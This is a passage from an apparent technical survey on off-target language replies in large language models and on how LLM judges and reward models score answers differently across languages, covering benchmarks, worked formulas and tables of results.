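A decoding mask blocks tokens in the wrong language before the software draws the next one. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network that uses the model's internal state at each step to predict which kinds of token may come next: Chinese and Japanese, Latin-script, symbols, or everything else. The software then removes any candidate token of a kind the network rules out. They trained the network on the model's own top candidates, after dividing each token's score by the length of its vector to remove the advantage of long vectors. In Qwen3-8B's translations, the mask cut the share with stray Latin letters from 12.1% to 2.0%, and translation quality stayed the same. It also blocked some legitimate English, such as product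 names. Among sentences whose reference translations sometimes contain Latin letters, the share of outputs with such letters fell from 46% to 26%, compared with 38% in the references. The mask only distinguishes scripts, so it can't stop an English reply to a Spanish request. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) proposes another remedy that needs no further training of the model.

Language vectors act earlier, on the model's internal state. Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, ran models on sentences with the same meaning in many languages and averaged the internal states for each language. Subtracting the average over all languages removes what the sentences have in common, mainly their content, and leaves a vector that represents, say, Russian. Adding a scaled copy of this vector at every layer pushes the reply towards Russian. If the request is in English,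 the method also subtracts the English vector. The right scale is hard to choose because too large a change damages the answer. An earlier method of this kind made models reply in the right language more often but made their answers less accurate. Sterz and colleagues report that their method reduced wrong-language replies across 18 languages and largely preserved accuracy.

A third approach changes the model permanently. Nie and colleagues switched off 100 of the neurons in Llama 3 8B, the small units that make up each layer. They chose the neurons that had mattered most at confusion points and much less after multilingual tuning. The share of lines in the right language rose from 36% to 78%, but it reached only 40% in Korean. The model lost little performance on two other language tasks.

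All of these methods need a definition of an error, which is not obvious because a Korean text about software, for example, may properly contain "Python". *TLPO* (2026), which trains models to avoid wrong-language tokens, therefore reports its test results under two rules, one that ignores English words and one that counts them all as errors.

### How common the fault is in 2026

Strong recent models rarely answer entirely in the wrong language when a request is in one widely used language. They still insert stray words, though one English word in a Hebrew sentence is a much smaller problem for a user than an English reply. In Zhang and colleagues' translation test of October 2025, Latin letters appeared where they didn't belong in 0.35% of outputs by Claude Sonnet 4, 0.50% by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.67% by GPT-5 and 5.07% by the largest Qwen3 model.

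For these models, p, the share of replies in the wrong language, is now close to zero in such cases, so any remaining gap between English and Russian scores must come from content or judge error. The same isn't true of small models or of languages with little training text, such as Zulu in the *HealMed* tests. In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave the Language Confusion Benchmark to six open models with at most 4 billion parameters, adding four example answers to each prompt. The models still sometimes replied in the wrong language, in patterns that differed a good deal between model families. These errors weren't consistently related to performance on other tasks, so Philippy and colleagues treat reply language as a separate problem from ability.

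Models that write out long reasoning before they answer can also carry the language of that reasoning into the answer. Training often rewards them only for a correct final answer, and Zhang and colleagues point out that this encourages reasoning in whichever language works best. *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (2026) describes puzzles with German answers on which Qwen3 models reasoned in English, reached the right solution and wrote "green" instead of "grün", which the scoring software marked as wrong.

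Many people mix languages in a single request, which makes the right reply language unclear. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, found 335 real ChatGPT conversations that mixed Korean and English, and users specified the reply language in only 45 of them. Their test uses two kinds of mixed request. The first is a sentence in one language with a few words from the other, such as an English question about why people do warm-up sets before exercise, with "warm-up sets" and "exercise" in Korean. The second is an instruction in one language about a text in the other. If a Korean instruction asks for a summary of an English text, the reply should normally be in Korean, but if it asks for corrections to an English draft, the reply should be in English.

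Oh and colleagues asked native speakers of Korean and English which reply language they would expect for each request, and kept only requests on which at least two agreed. The judges expected English replies to English sentences with a few Korean words, but GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from November 2025, replied in English less than a quarter of the time. When the sentence was Korean with some English words, both models replied in Korean every time. GPT-5.1 did even worse on English sentences with a few Chinese words, replying in English to only 8.8% of them.

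This is the opposite of Llama 3's tendency to fall back on English. Oh and colleagues found that the models tended to follow superficial features of the request, such as how much of it was in each script and which language the last word was in. The scores may understate how reasonable some of these replies are, because GPT-4o had inserted the Korean words into existing questions, and someone who really writes such a sentence may well be happy to read Korean. Still, for more than 92% of these requests, the judges said a reply in the other language would at least make them specify the language next time. When the request named the reply language, all five models in the test replied in it almost every time.

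## How off-target replies distort quality scores

A model can lose many points or none for replying in the wrong language, depending on how the judge treats such replies. Some judges overlook the language even when instructed to check it.

### Judges that overlook the language

In *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023) trained open models on machine-translated requests and answers, then tested them on 50 requests that native speakers had translated. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, graded each answer from 1 to 3. The grading prompt required answers to be in the language of the request. Given a Chinese request for help planning a wedding, one model replied in English that it would be happy to help and asked for more details. GPT-3.5 gave this reply a 3, called it polite and friendly, and did not mention the language.

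A pairwise comparison can go wrong in the same way. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (Raju, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes a request for an answer in Hungarian about how the economy works. One model writes a detailed English answer with bulleted lists, and another writes a short answer in Hungarian. The judge, GPT-4o, rates the English one higher. GPT-4o also tended to prefer long explanations in programming tasks, even when the code was worse, so the English answer's detail may partly explain its higher rating. The example doesn't show how often this error occurs. Raju and colleagues started from the standard MT-Bench judge prompt, which doesn't ask for any particular language, and changed it to penalize replies in the wrong one.

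Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, tested whether unwanted foreign text systematically affects how judge models grade Korean answers. They wrote 90 requests, collected answers from 31 models and had people grade the answers from 1 to 5. In a sample of these answers, they found 149 with unwanted non-Korean characters or sentences. They then compared how far each judge model's grades were from the human grades for these 149 answers and for the full set. The pattern of errors differed significantly, most clearly for EXAONE 3.0, a small model trained on Korean and English text.

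Son and colleagues conclude that judges fail to penalize text in the wrong language. Their evidence is indirect, because answers with stray English may have other faults that the judges also misjudged. They also suspect Prometheus 2, a model trained for grading, of favouring English. Answers that it misjudged but its parent model judged correctly averaged 766 English characters, compared with 673 in the reverse case. A difference that small could simply reflect longer answers.

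Comparing two versions of the same answer avoids this problem. In *MM-Eval*, Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o insert foreign words into good answers in seven languages, checked the results by hand, and counted how often a judge rated the clean version higher. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-3.5 scored 53.7%, GPT-4o 69.2%, GPT-4 82.6%, and a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained for grading 97.6%. GPT-3.5's result fits the wedding example, although an answer entirely in English should be much easier to detect than a few foreign words. The Llama result shows that a model can learn to penalize this fault quite reliably.

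### How the judge's treatment changes the average

Yang and colleagues also told their judge to require the right language. The more strictly a judge applies this rule, the more the quality score becomes a language test. The average score for a language is:

S = p × q_on + (1 − p) × q_off

Here p is the share of replies in the right language, whereas in the earlier formula it was the share in the wrong one. Replies in the right language have an average grade of q_on, and the rest have an average grade of q_off.

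Suppose that a model replies in Russian to only one Russian request in ten, so p = 0.1, and that its Russian answers average 7.5. If the judge gives its English answers 0, the average is 0.1 × 7.5 + 0.9 × 0, or 0.75. If the judge gives them 2.5, the average is 3.0, and if it ignores the language and gives them 8, the average is 7.95. For a model that replies in Russian nine times in ten, the judge's treatment of the rest matters much less:

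| Grade for English answers (q_off) | Average if p = 0.1 | Average if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 6.75 |
| 2.5 | 3.00 | 7.00 |
| 8 | 7.95 | 7.55 |

The strict judge scores the first model so low that it seems barely able to answer questions, even though its Russian answers average 7.5. The judge that ignores language scores it higher than the model that usually replies in Russian. If a developer relied on that judge and trained the first model to always reply in Russian, its score would fall from 7.95 to 7.5.

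This may partly explain why Llama 3 8B scored so much lower in Russian on the Alpagasus requests than on MT-Bench. The judge prompt for Alpagasus required replies to be in the right language, but the standard MT-Bench prompt doesn't, although Yang and colleagues may have adapted it.

### The same answers graded twice

A real case shows how much can depend on the judge. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade the Alpagasus answers that GPT-4 had graded first, again from 0 to 10:

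| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9.60 | 9.68 | 0.08 |
| Spanish | 8.34 | 8.99 | 0.65 |
| Italian | 6.66 | 7.65 | 0.99 |
| French | 6.43 | 7.64 | 1.21 |
| German | 4.69 | 6.40 | 1.71 |
| Russian | 2.21 | 4.51 | 2.30 |
| Japanese | 0.76 | 2.97 | 2.21 |

Yang and colleagues took the agreement between the two judges as a sign that their findings were robust. But the gap between English and Russian shrank from 7.39 to 5.17 points, and the gap between English and Japanese from 8.84 to 6.71, even though the answers were the same.

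A likely explanation is that GPT-4 gave almost no credit for English replies to Japanese requests, while GPT-4o gave partial credit. In the invented example, raising q_off from 0 to 2.5 raised the average from 0.75 to 3.0, close to the change in Japanese. The increases also fit the rates of wrong-language replies that Nie and colleagues measured for the same model on other requests. Dividing each language's increase by its rate gives the extra credit per wrong-language reply that would explain the increase, which is between 2.1 and 3.2 points for Spanish, French, German, Russian and Japanese.

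Yang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and a simpler one fits about as well. If GPT-4o took off 30% fewer points than GPT-4 for every kind of fault, the Russian average would rise to 4.55 and the German one to 6.28, both very close to the actual figures. Only the Japanese estimate would be clearly wrong, at 3.53 when the actual average is 2.97.

Judges differ a good deal in how they grade. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) compared four judges and nine ways of prompting them in 27 languages. The choice of judge accounted for 8.7% of the variation in scores, and the prompting method for 1.2%.

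The test with inserted words slightly favours the partial-credit explanation, since GPT-4o preferred the clean version less often than GPT-4 did. But Son and colleagues used a different version of GPT-4 from the one that graded the Alpagasus answers, and a few foreign words are a much smaller fault than a reply in English. A stronger test would be to average the scores of the English and Japanese replies to the Japanese requests separately. If partial credit is the whole explanation, only the English replies' scores should have risen.

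The change of judge had the opposite effect on win rates. With GPT-4o as the judge in X-AlpacaEval, Llama 3 8B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 24.9% to 35.1% in English but only from 7.8% to 8.4% in Russian, so the gap grew from 17 to 27 percentage points. Partial credit helps little in a pairwise comparison, because a reply that scores 2.5 still loses to a good Russian answer, as a reply that scores 0 would. Some of the change may be due to the judge's settings, because Yang and colleagues had to run GPT-4o with settings calibrated for GPT-4 Turbo.

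### Ways to separate language from quality

Once they had seen GPT-3.5 overlook the language, Chen and colleagues took that decision away from the judge. They ran language identification software on every reply and multiplied the judge's grade by the result:

score = judge's grade × language check

The check is 1 if the reply is in the language of the request and 0 if it isn't, so the wedding reply drops from 3 to 0. The average is now p × q_on, regardless of how the judge scores wrong-language replies. This treats such replies consistently, but a low average can still mean either poor answers or answers in the wrong language.

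To tell these apart, Chen and colleagues compared each model's score before and after the check. In terms of the formula, the difference is:

score before − score after = (1 − p) × q_off

A large difference means that a model often gives good answers in the wrong language. Models tuned only on English had by far the largest differences. Chen and colleagues tuned models from the multilingual BLOOM family with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters. The larger BLOOM models were no better than the smaller ones at replying in the right language.

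This measure works only if the judge ignores the language when scoring. In the example with p = 0.1, the difference is 7.2 points if the judge gives English answers 8, but 2.25 points if it gives them 2.5. If the judge always gives English answers 0, the difference is 0, even for a model that never replies in the right language. Reporting p directly avoids this problem.

In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) labeled each answer separately for correctness and language. Ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answered questions in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi. Each question named one of these six as the reply language, giving 36 combinations. M-Prometheus 14B, an open model trained to grade in many languages, judged the free-text answers. It was told to grade only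 the central fact and not to penalize a different reply language.

In a manual review of a sample of 972 replies, 61.4% were in the requested language, 15.4% were in another language and 9.5% were in a mixture. Another 12.7% were impossible to classify, including single-letter answers to multiple-choice questions. Models followed requests for English least often (34.0%), so they were not simply defaulting to English.

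Recalculating accuracy for only the replies that the software labelled as being in the requested language changed the results for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. When asked to reply in a language other than English, the models had originally scored 11.7 percentage points higher if the question was in English. This advantage fell to 8.1 points, because part of it had come from models that ignored a request for, say, Korean and gave the right answer in English. For questions in languages other than English, the advantage of asking for an English reply grew from 8.3 to 13.5 points.

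Leaving out off-target replies can introduce a new distortion, because the remaining replies aren't a random sample. If a model replies in Korean only when the subject is easy to discuss in Korean, its Korean answers will look better than they would if it always replied in Korean. Yeom and colleagues therefore treat the recalculated figures as describing the selected replies, not the effect of language.

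Telling a judge to ignore the language isn't fully reliable either. M-Prometheus agreed with the human reviewers on 81.5% of replies in the requested language, 74.3% of those in another language and 70.2% of mixed ones. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) reports that judges changed their verdicts in 10% to 14% of cases when the language of the answers changed, even though they were prompted not to favour any language.

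### Errors in identifying the language

When there are too many replies for people to read, both the language check and separate labels need software to identify the language of each reply. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language identification programs on lines of web text in 109 languages, labelled by native speakers. It used the F1 score, which has a maximum of 100 and is high only if a program finds most of the lines in a language and rarely assigns other lines to it.

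Most of the language-identification programs averaged in the 60s across the languages they cover. A widely used fastText model averaged 72.6, compared with 92.2 on clean, professionally translated sentences. The averages across languages weight each one equally, including many with little text online, so the programs should do better in Russian or Chinese. They should also do better on chatbot replies, which are usually tidier than web pages. In languages such as Zulu, however, both the chatbot and the programs have had little text to learn from, so identification errors may be common in the same languages where chatbots often reply in the wrong language.

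Asking a chat model to identify the language doesn't solve this. GPT-5 nearly matched GlotLID, the best of the programs, on 76 languages that most of the programs cover (91.8 against 93.5). But on African languages, it scored 66.6 against GlotLID's 90.6.

Short replies are difficult for any language identification method. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues removed lines of fewer than ten characters because many were too short for identification to make sense. The reply "Toyota", for example, could be in almost any language that uses Latin letters. Mixed text is also difficult because it may have no single right label. When a line contained several languages and none dominated, the researchers kept more than one label for it.

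Yeom and colleagues designed their automatic language label with these cases in mind. It uses the script to recognize Korean, Japanese, Chinese and Hindi, and fastText to distinguish languages in Latin letters. It ignores short strings in Latin letters and passes a reply if at least 75% of the remaining letters are in the requested language. The label agreed with the human reviewers on 85.6% of replies. It rejected 8% of the replies that the reviewers had accepted, and the reviewers had not accepted 14% of the replies that it passed. It also rarely detected mixed languages.

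Errors of this size can make a quality gap appear where none exists. Suppose a model always replies in Hindi when asked to, and its answers deserve 7.5 on average. If the software wrongly rejects 8% of them and those score 0, the average falls to 6.9. If the software makes no such mistakes in English, a model that answers equally well in both languages will seem 0.6 points worse in Hindi.

Code causes a similar problem. If a Russian user asks for a Python function, a good reply may be mostly code with English keywords, plus a sentence or two of Russian. Software that looks at the whole reply could easily label it as English, and a correct answer would then score 0. Chen and colleagues mention code and translation as possible exceptions to the rule that a reply should match the language of the request, but their formula treats all requests alike. Researchers can avoid most of these errors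 by removing code before they identify the language and by setting aside replies with too little text left.

### Whether a good answer in the wrong language deserves zero

A model's English replies reveal little about what it would have written in Russian, so it's best not to grade them as Russian answers when testing whether the model answers worse in Russian. The average grade of the Russian replies is better evidence, though it may still contain judge error of the kind that *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* found. The share of replies in Russian should be reported alongside that average as a separate result.

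Many comparisons need a single number, however, so someone has to decide how to score a reply in the wrong language. Chen and colleagues give it 0, while the lowest grade their judge can give is 1. A helpful English reply about the wedding therefore ranks below a useless Chinese one. The human raters in their study followed a similar rule, which put wrong-language replies in the same category as unreadable ones.

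That rule makes sense for a user who reads only Chinese, but someone who also reads English well may find an English reply nearly as useful as a Chinese one. Suppose that 30% of the people who write to a chatbot in Russian can use an English answer that deserves a 9, and that the rest get nothing from it. The answer's average score across all of these users is 2.7. The real average would depend on the language and the users, many of whom can paste a reply into translation software, but it would rarely be exactly 0 or as high as 9.

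A score of zero is also too harsh for small lapses, such as one English sentence in a long, otherwise excellent Russian answer. A score that falls with the amount of text in the wrong language would be fairer.

But giving partial credit to replies in the wrong language can do harm when developers use the scores to train a model. If the model's Russian answers deserve only 2 and its English replies to Russian requests earn 2.7, training will push it towards English. The average score would rise, but the 70% of users who can't read English would get an unusable answer instead of a poor one.

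## Whether judge models grade all languages alike

Researchers isolate judge error by translating an English answer and having a judge model grade both versions. If the translation is faithful, both versions deserve the same grade, so any difference comes from the judge.

Such experiments have found three kinds of error. A constant shift raises or lowers the score of every answer in a language by roughly the same amount. A compressed scale pulls grades towards the middle, so good answers score too low and poor ones too high. Inconsistency means the judge's mistakes vary from answer to answer without a clear direction.

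Each does something different to a measured gap. Suppose a judge grades English answers correctly from 1 to 5, and a model's Hindi answers deserve half a point less than its English ones. The table shows the gap that the judge would report for a strong model and a weak one:

| Judge's error in Hindi | Strong model (deserves 4.5 and 4.0) | Weak model (deserves 2.0 and 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
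| Adds 0.4 points | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Halves the distance of every grade from 3 | 1.0 | −0.25 |
| Adds or takes off 0.5 points at random | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The compressed scale doubles the strong model's gap and makes the weak model look better in Hindi than in English. Random errors cancel out over many answers, except near the ends of the scale. The judge can only err downward on an answer that deserves the top score of 5, so if it gives half of such answers a 4, their average drops to 4.5.

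Random judging errors in pairwise comparisons pull a model's win rate toward 50% instead of canceling out. If a model should win 10% of comparisons in Hindi, but the judge picks effectively at random in 40% of them, its measured win rate is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 50%, or 26%.

### The same answers in 23 languages

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (July 2026) looked for shifts using RewardBench, a set of English requests each paired with a better and a worse answer, and M-RewardBench, its translation into 22 other languages. The requests cover ordinary chat, harder chat, reasoning (mathematics and code) and safety.

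Four judge models graded the answers from 1 to 5: Aya Expanse 32B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and M-Prometheus 14B. Four reward models also scored them. All eight scored only the worse answer of each pair, about 400 per language, because the worse answers' scores were more spread out. Many of the better answers scored near the top of the scale, where differences between languages are harder to see.

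These are the judge models' average grades in some of the languages:

| Language | Chat | Hard chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.14 | 4.08 | 3.70 | 2.91 | 3.71 |
| Greek | 4.00 | 3.82 | 3.45 | 2.79 | 3.51 |
| Japanese | 3.90 | 3.65 | 3.57 | 2.70 | 3.46 |
| Hebrew | 4.00 | 3.92 | 3.31 | 2.54 | 3.44 |
| Russian | 3.81 | 3.59 | 3.44 | 2.55 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 3.80 | 3.48 | 3.47 | 2.59 | 3.33 |
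| German | 3.75 | 3.34 | 3.42 | 2.51 | 3.25 |
| English | 3.72 | 3.33 | 3.37 | 2.59 | 3.25 |
| Spanish | 3.66 | 3.35 | 3.38 | 2.58 | 3.24 |
| French | 3.66 | 3.31 | 3.34 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
| Italian | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.38 | 2.48 | 3.20 |

The same answers scored half a point higher in Hindi than in Italian, but Hindi is an outlier. Scores in the other 22 languages lie within 0.31 points of each other. The difference from English is close to zero in German, Spanish and French, 0.10 points in Russian and 0.21 in Japanese. Answers in Hebrew scored near the top for chat but not for reasoning or safety, so the difference also depends on the kind of request.

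How scores differ between languages also depends on the judge. M-Prometheus, the only one of the four judges trained specifically to grade in many languages, gave English its highest average score for reasoning. For chat, it gave only Hindi and Greek higher averages than English. A correction calculated for one judge may therefore be wrong for another.

The reward models showed a clearer pattern. On a common scale, English had the lowest average score of the 23 languages (−0.54) and Greek the highest (0.54). Answers tended to score higher in languages with less text in Common Crawl (rank correlation −0.81). This correlation was weaker for the judge models.

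Two newer judges, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 32B, graded the hard chat and safety answers. With GPT-4.1 mini, the averages for the highest and lowest languages differed by 0.55 points on hard chat and 0.63 on safety. With Qwen3 32B, they differed by 0.71 and 1.28. In all four cases, Hindi and Hebrew were among the three highest-scoring languages and English was among the three lowest. Both models are far weaker than the best of late 2026, so today's strongest judges may well show smaller differences between languages.

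The experiment works only if the translations are faithful, and accounts differ on how they were made. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* describes them as professional translations checked by people, while Son and colleagues describe M-RewardBench as machine-translated. Still, bad translations should lower the scores in other languages, but those scores were higher. The judge models also received their instructions in the language of the answer, which might have affected their grades. That can't be the whole explanation, because the reward models received no instructions and favoured lower-resource languages even more clearly.

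### Why accuracy on pairs misses a shift

Developers usually test a judge or reward model on pairs of answers and count how often it scores the better one higher. This test doesn't detect a judge that raises or lowers every score in a language by the same amount. If two Hindi answers deserve 4 and 2, a judge that adds half a point in Hindi gives them 4.5 and 2.5, which is still the right order. The eight evaluators' average accuracy on the chat and safety pairs was between 80% and 91%, and for most it was only a few points lower in other languages than in English.

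The shift does matter when developers apply a fixed cutoff to scores, for example to decide which answers are good enough to train on. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* set the cutoff at the median, so half of all answers passed, and compared pass rates across languages. With the reward models, the highest and lowest rates differed by 43 percentage points for hard chat and by 33 on average across the four kinds of request. The difference was 14 to 20 points with GPT-4.1 mini and 30 to 33 with Qwen3 32B.

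One of the reward models, Skywork-Llama, correctly ranked 93% of the English safety pairs and 87% of the Ukrainian ones. But 67% of the Ukrainian answers passed the cutoff, compared with 23% of the English ones. For one pair, about whether free speech leads to hate speech, the model ranked the better answer higher in both languages but scored the worse answer −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian.

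Studies that compare average pointwise scores across languages have the same weakness, even if the judge has been reliable at comparing pairs of answers. One remedy is to estimate the shift and subtract it. When the researchers subtracted each language's deviation from the overall average, the average difference in pass rates fell from 33 to 12 points.

Subtracting each language's average grade works here because every language had the same answers. Doing this with a model's own answers would remove the real quality gap along with the judge's bias. Someone measuring that gap would need to take the averages from a separate set of answers that deserve the same grade in every language, scored by the same judge.

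### Whether unfamiliar text explains the shift

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* proposes that judge models are more generous in languages they handle less well because they are less certain what good text looks like in those languages and so apply a less strict standard.

To test this on the reward models, the researchers measured how surprising each answer was to the language model underlying the reward model. A token with probability p has a surprise of −ln p, and they added this up over the whole answer. An average per token would have hidden most of the difference, because tokenizers split unfamiliar languages into more pieces. For one model, the average total was 9,441 in Hebrew and 3,603 in English, while the averages per token were almost the same. They then treated each score as a sum:

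score = content + β × surprise + constant for the language + random error

Here β is the number of points that each unit of surprise adds. If uncertainty were the whole explanation, the constant would be the same for every language.

Languages with more surprising text got higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81 for the four reward models combined but only 0.35 to 0.67 for each one separately. In an analysis of 36,800 scores, knowing the language improved predictions even after accounting for surprise, in 15 of 16 combinations of reward model and request type. For Skywork-Llama on hard chat, surprise alone explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and adding the language raised this to 20.5%. For a reward model built on Qwen2, surprise alone explained 21.9% of the variation on reasoning, and adding the language raised this by only 2.6 percentage points.

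The researchers also compared answers within each language. If uncertainty raises scores, a surprising Hindi answer should score higher than an unsurprising one. On chat requests, three of the four reward models tended to score surprising answers lower. This test is hard to interpret because a long answer has more total surprise than a short one, so the result partly depends on whether a reward model scores long answers higher. Unfamiliarity may contribute to the shift, but these results don't show that it is the cause.

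### Good answers marked down and poor ones marked up

In MM-Eval, published in October 2024, Son and colleagues found that judge models' scores fell in a narrow range. The test used Belebele, a set of reading-comprehension questions that people had translated into 122 languages. Judges graded answers to a request for an example of a reading test in a particular language. The good answer was a real item from Belebele, and the bad one was a nonsensical mix of a passage, a question and answer choices from different items. Judges graded 50 items in each language.

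The less text a language had in Common Crawl, the smaller the gap between the average scores for good and bad answers, because good answers scored lower and bad ones scored higher. This happened with GPT-4, with the open judge Prometheus 2 and with the reward model Skywork-Llama, which *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* later tested.

Son and colleagues summarized this in an index. Let D be the average score of the good answers in a language minus that of the bad ones:

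consistency index = average over all languages of (D / largest D in any language)

If D is 4 in English, 3 in Hindi and 2 in Amharic, the index is (1 + 0.75 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.75. Proprietary judges scored around 0.8 or higher, while open judges and reward models rarely got above 0.6. The index doesn't detect a constant shift in scores, though Son and colleagues present an index of 1 as the mark of a perfectly fair judge. A judge that added a point to every Hindi answer could still have an index of 1, because good and bad answers would rise equally and D would stay the same.

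Some individual errors were extreme. Prometheus 2 gave one good answer a 5 in English but a 1 in Malayalam, where it wrote that the question was "disconnected from the passage". It gave a scrambled test a 1 in English but a 5 in Amharic, where it wrote that the passage supported the question well. The model apparently could interpret so little of the text in these two languages that it fabricated reasons for its grades.

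Enough errors like these would compress the average scores even if the judge had no particular liking for the middle of the scale. Suppose that a share g of its grades are guesses that average 3:

average grade = (1 − g) × deserved grade + g × 3

If g is 0.3, answers that deserve a 5 average 4.4 and answers that deserve a 1 average 1.6.

### Whether the two findings conflict

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* and Son and colleagues both found that poor answers score too high in lower-resource languages. The findings would conflict only if good answers also scored too high, which *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* didn't test because it graded only the worse answer of each pair.

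Its data also show signs of a compressed scale. After the researchers removed the differences between the languages' average scores, the reward models' scores varied most in English and least in Persian, Turkish and Hindi. The standard deviation in Hindi was 79% of that in English. One reward model, URM, ranked 97% of chat pairs correctly in English but only 56% in Hebrew, a gap that a constant shift in scores couldn't cause.

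Compression doesn't fully explain the Hindi grades. The worse chat answers averaged 3.72 in English and 4.14 in Hindi. Compression towards 3, the middle of the scale, would have put the Hindi average below 3.72. Unless the judges' grades converge on a point well above 3, the judges must also be grading Hindi answers higher overall.

The studies also cover different languages, and none of the 23 in the later one has as little text as Amharic, so its judges probably understood most of what they graded. In those languages, a shift toward generous scores may cause more error than misunderstanding does, while the reverse may be true in Amharic. Grading the better answers in M-RewardBench would help settle this.

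Other studies have also found errors in both directions. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a review, describes a test by Hada and colleagues of GPT-4 in nine languages. GPT-4 tended to give high scores when people disagreed about an answer, especially in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies from 2025 in which judge models scored text in lower-resource languages too low. These findings can both be true if the answers differed in quality.

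### Verdicts that change with the language

Fu and Liu (2025) tested how consistently judges grade the same content in 25 languages. The same review gives their result as an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3. Kappa measures how much more often verdicts agree than they would by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a judge has two possible verdicts and uses them equally often, its verdicts in two languages would agree 50% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.3 means they agree about 65% of the time. Consistency was especially poor in low-resource languages, and neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved it.

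Newer judges do much better in English and Chinese. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (June 2026) used LLMBar, a set of 419 requests that each have two answers, one of which clearly follows the instructions better. GPT-4.1 mini translated them into Chinese and also into a mixture of Chinese and English, with instructions to keep every error. Four judges compared each pair in both orders. The table shows how often they chose the better answer, counting a tie as half, and how often their verdict changed between English and Chinese, in percent:

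| Judge | Correct in English | Correct in Chinese | Changed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.8 | 72.8 | 14.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9 | 74.3 | 14.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8 | 83.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5 | 87.8 | 11.1 |

With the mixed-language versions, verdicts changed in 10.7% to 12.9% of cases. The changes weren't purely random, since roughly 10% of GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts went from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right in the switch from English to Chinese.

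Translation may have caused some of this, for example by accidentally fixing a flaw in the worse answer. Leaving out 19 requests with suspicious translations lowered the rates only slightly, to between 9.1% and 13.8%. But small differences in wording can also change a close verdict, and the test had no reworded English versions for comparison. The language itself may therefore account for less than the 11% to 14%.

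The judges also compared the better English answer with its own Chinese translation, where the right verdict is a tie. They called a tie in 82% to 98% of cases. When they chose a winner, all four chose Chinese more often than English. Claude Haiku chose Chinese most often, in 15.0% of cases, and chose English in 2.6%.

Weak judges can be far less consistent in languages with little training text. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) took ten good answers per language and damaged them in known ways, such as dropping sentences or changing numbers. A compressed version of Qwen2.5 7B then compared each good answer with its damaged versions, in both orders. It chose the same answer in both orders for 63% of the pairs in English, 67% in Hindi, 64% in Arabic and 48% in Swahili. Ten answers per language are too few to draw conclusions from the difference between English and Hindi, but this judge would be of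 little use in Swahili.

The language of a judge's instructions can affect how consistently it grades the same answers. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini grade the same English answers on 13 different scales, including odd ones such as 0.74 to 1.48. They converted all grades to a scale of 0 to 100 and counted how often a grade differed by more than 10 points from the one given on a scale of 0 to 5. For Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, grades differed by that much in 10.2% of cases with English instructions, 13.8% with Japanese, 15.6% with Korean and 17.6% with Chinese. But on mathematics problems, grades were more stable with Japanese and Chinese instructions than with English ones. Keeping the instructions in one language removes this source of error from a comparison.

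Inconsistent judging makes win rates less reliable, but a very low win rate shows that the judge can't be guessing often. A model wins about half of the comparisons that a judge decides at random. Llama 3 8B won only 7.8% of the Russian comparisons in X-AlpacaEval, so GPT-4 can have decided at most about 16% of them at random.

### English against another language

Judges sometimes have to compare answers in two different languages, for instance when one model replies in English and the other doesn't. Zhou and colleagues tested this with MMMLU, a set of exam questions that professional translators put into 14 languages. They gave judges a correct and a wrong answer to each of 11,478 questions, one in English and the other in another language, such as Swahili. They instructed the judges to ignore the language of the answers and pick one, with no ties allowed.

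They measured the preference for English as:

preference = accuracy when the right answer is in English − accuracy when the wrong answer is in English

If a judge is right 85% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second, its preference is 20 percentage points. Most of the seven judges favoured English answers when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, they differed. Aya Expanse still almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus almost always favoured the other language.

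This result seems to contradict *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, but the tests differed. In that paper, the answers were equivalent and the judges could call a tie. In this test, one answer was wrong and the judges had to pick one, so a judge that couldn't tell which was correct could choose by language. A judge may also have failed to recognize a correct answer in Swahili, which would only look like a preference for English. Two of the judges did little better than chance in Swahili and Yoruba even when both answers were in the same language.

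Zhou and colleagues also tested whether judges simply prefer text to which they assign a higher probability. This explained only part of M-Prometheus's language preference, and it explained the least in Yoruba. A higher probability didn't fully make up for an answer being in a disfavoured language.

These results matter little for studies that grade answers one at a time or compare answers in the same language, but they matter for win rates when one model often replies in the wrong language. If that reply is in English, the judge may give it an undeserved advantage, in addition to any leniency about the wrong language.

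### A preference for translated text

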